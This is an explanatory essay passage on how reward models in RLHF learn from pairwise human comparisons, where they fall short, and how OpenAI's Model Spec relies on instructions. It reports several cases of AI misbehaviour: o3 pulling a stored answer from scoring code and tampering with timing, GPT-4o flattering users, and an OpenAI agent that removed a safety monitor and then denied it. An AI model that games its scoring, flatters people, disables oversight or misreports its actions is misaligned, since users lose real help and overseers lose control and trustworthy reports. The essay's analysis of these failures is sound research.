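Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1.

Suppose Maya asks what to cook with the vegetables in her fridge, and the reward model scores a recipe 3 and a list of general tips 1. The formula then gives an 88% probability that a rater prefers the recipe. Each time a rater chooses the recipe, training widens the gap between the scores slightly, in proportion to the 12% probability given to the tips, and each time a rater chooses the tips, training narrows the gap in proportion to the 88% given to the recipe. If three quarters of raters choose the recipe, the gap settles at about 1.1, where the formula gives 75%.

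Training changes an answer's score by adjusting parameters that also affect the scores of other answers. A rater's choice between answers about vegetables can therefore raise the score of a clear lentil recipe that no rater has read. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

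### What the scores leave undetermined

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that adding the same number to both answers' scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the number added can be different for every prompt. The comparisons therefore rank the answers to each prompt separately, and a score of 5 for a recipe and 3 for pension advice doesn't mean that people value the recipe more.

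Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. Russell's pizza customer, for example, prefers plain to pineapple, sausage to plain and pineapple to sausage. Suppose raters make each of these choices 73% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest pattern the formula can express, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often, so the model's ranking depends on which questions the company happened to ask. If the three pairs come up equally often, all three pizzas get the same score. But if raters almost never see pineapple next to sausage, the scores come out near 2 for sausage, 1 for plain and 0 for pineapple. The model then predicts that raters would choose sausage over pineapple 88% of the time, although they would actually choose pineapple 73% of the time.

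Pooling many raters can also make different preferences produce the same choices. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, their choices split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal such groups. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people who have to choose between answers they can't compare will look irrational to the machine, because they may choose differently when asked again.

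### How much raters judge, and how often they agree

In 2022, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described a reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts, with raters ranking four to nine answers to each. A year later, Meta reported in *Llama 2* collecting about 1.4 million comparisons of answers that averaged about 234 tokens. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 26 million pairs of answers, but language models did much of the labelling, guided by a smaller set of human judgements. Even 26 million pairs include fewer than one in 10²⁴⁹² of the possible 500-token answers.

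In OpenAI's 2022 work, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This could happen if all raters shared the same view but departed from it in about one choice in six, or if their tastes differed. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of its training raters 72% of the time and those of new raters 70% of the time, about as well as one rater would predict another's.

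A reward model can agree with human raters and still be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters work under time pressure and may reward a confident but incorrect answer. A model that predicted their judgements perfectly would reward that answer too.

### Unfamiliar questions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well reward models handle new material. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them real questions that people asked chatbots and that earlier tests hadn't used. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, which is widely used.

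Part of that drop comes from the format, because the older test offered only two answers. If its errors were independent, a reward model that rates the good answer above a single bad one 90% of the time would rate it above three bad ones only 73% of the time. The format alone would lower its score by 17 points, so the drop is weaker evidence that reward models struggle with unfamiliar questions than it first appears.

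The best model, from the Skywork family, averaged 84.1%, but its accuracy varied widely by type of question. It scored 98.4% at telling relevant answers from ones that missed the point, but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Even the lower score is far above the 25% expected from guessing. But a program can check for a missing letter with certainty, so a learned score is a poor substitute for an exact test where one exists.

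A high score on a test of this kind doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results in training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues report that their own test predicts training results better. They also found that a reward model can do much worse at training a chatbot from a different model family than its own. This suggests that a reward model's scores depend on which chatbot wrote an answer as well as on how good the answer is.

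### Pushing the score too far

A reward model can be right about almost every answer and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top score. A program that writes four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick one of these answers about 0.4% of the time, while a program that writes ten thousand will almost certainly pick one. Reinforcement learning searches differently, but it also moves the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model scores too highly by mistake.

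Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested what happens when answers are optimised against a learned copy of a judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the judge, because people couldn't have rated so many answers. They trained smaller reward models to copy its choices, then optimised answers against the copies. The copies' scores kept rising, while the judge's score rose at first and then fell. It fell less with larger copies or more training data. The experiment shows how a copy of a judge fails when answers are optimised heavily against it, but it doesn't measure how far the judge was from what people want.

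In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The ratings did come from users, but what users liked in a single reply was a poor guide to what they wanted from an adviser.

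### Scoring a day's work

Christiano and colleagues found that once a clip is long enough to follow, the time people need to judge it grows roughly in proportion to its length. At that rate, nobody could compare two runs of an agent that works all day, so developers score the result or have another model read the record of the run.

For software, the usual score is whether the finished program passes automated tests. This takes few resources and is hard to dispute, but it treats a tidy repair and a reckless one as equal if both pass. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds detail by sorting an agent's attempts at a task by outcome, then comparing attempts with the same outcome in pairs. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, and the method compares at most 20 of them, in rounds like those of a chess tournament. It then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The method ranks a handful of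 complete runs on one task and doesn't compare them with runs on any other task.

Where no test exists, developers can use a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer must do, and an AI judge to apply it. OpenAI described such a system on its alignment blog in March 2026. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, reads a conversation and a rubric and gives the model's reply a mark from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median mark decides whether the reply passes. When the judge and the human label disagree, staff check whether the rubric, the judge's reading of it or the label is wrong. The system grades single replies, which are much easier to check than a day of actions.

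OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested longer professional tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Experts compared the finished documents without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated judge agreed with them 66% of the time. These experts had far more information to judge from than the raters of 2022 but didn't agree any more often.

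*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives direct evidence that models learn to satisfy the scoring instead of the person. In one of several cases, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer where the scoring code had already stored it, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing so that the program looked fast. When asked afterwards whether the user had intended this, the model answered no. It could tell what the user wanted, but its training had rewarded high scores, so better inference of preferences wouldn't have prevented the failure.

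### What raters never see

Chatbots give useful answers to many questions that no rater has seen, which is good evidence that sparse judgements can guide behaviour across a space nobody could list. But these judgements are only part of the reason the answers are useful. Before any rater is involved, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what recipes and apologies look like, and the raters' comparisons mostly select among things it can already do.

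Human ratings of chatbot replies are much weaker evidence about complete futures than about the replies. Suppose Alice asks a chatbot whether to work in the library or the mine, and someone else spends a few minutes comparing two replies. This rater doesn't see what Alice does next or how either career turns out. A reward model could predict every such choice between replies correctly without containing any information about which life Alice would prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility, even for the replies.

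Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. They propose that a general assistant should instead follow standards for good assistants negotiated by the people affected. An accountant works in roughly this way, serving clients well without needing to know what each of them wants from life.

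### Taking people at their word

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also avoids estimating a complete ranking. The October 2026 version has five main values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits that remain. The model then only has to compare ways of carrying out the current request.

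Language can express preferences that simple scores can't, such as Maya's wish to cook exactly one of lunch and dinner. She can also correct the assistant when it misunderstands, without anyone retraining a reward model.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. The robot in an assistance game has no such rule. It acts on its best estimate of θ and defers to the person only when that estimate is uncertain enough to make deferring worthwhile. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that if models chose which instructions to obey, the company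 would in effect be deciding what is moral for everyone who uses them.

The drawback appears when instructions don't cover a choice. An instruction of twenty tokens can carry at most about 330 bits, and an agent that works for a day may make thousands of choices the instruction doesn't mention. If Maya tells an agent to cut her food bill, she probably won't think to add that it mustn't cancel the vegetable box she buys to support a neighbour. The same passage of the Spec recognises that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users didn't anticipate. It asks the model to consider how the person would respond to overlooked consequences, and other sections tell it to use past conversations and to ask when something is unclear.

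All of this requires predicting what Maya wants, so the agent still has to infer her preferences, though on a smaller scale. Deciding about the vegetable box is easier than ranking whole lives because the agent can ask one question and get an answer. But it can't ask about every choice, and it already needs some idea of what she cares about to know which choices are worth asking about.

Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec gives models too little help with difficult cases, because many of its new examples have obvious answers. He likes its discussion of the letter and the spirit of instructions, but regrets that users can now override the rule about controlling side effects. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Few people would think to tell an agent to leave a safety monitor running, but a week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents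 had removed one and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).
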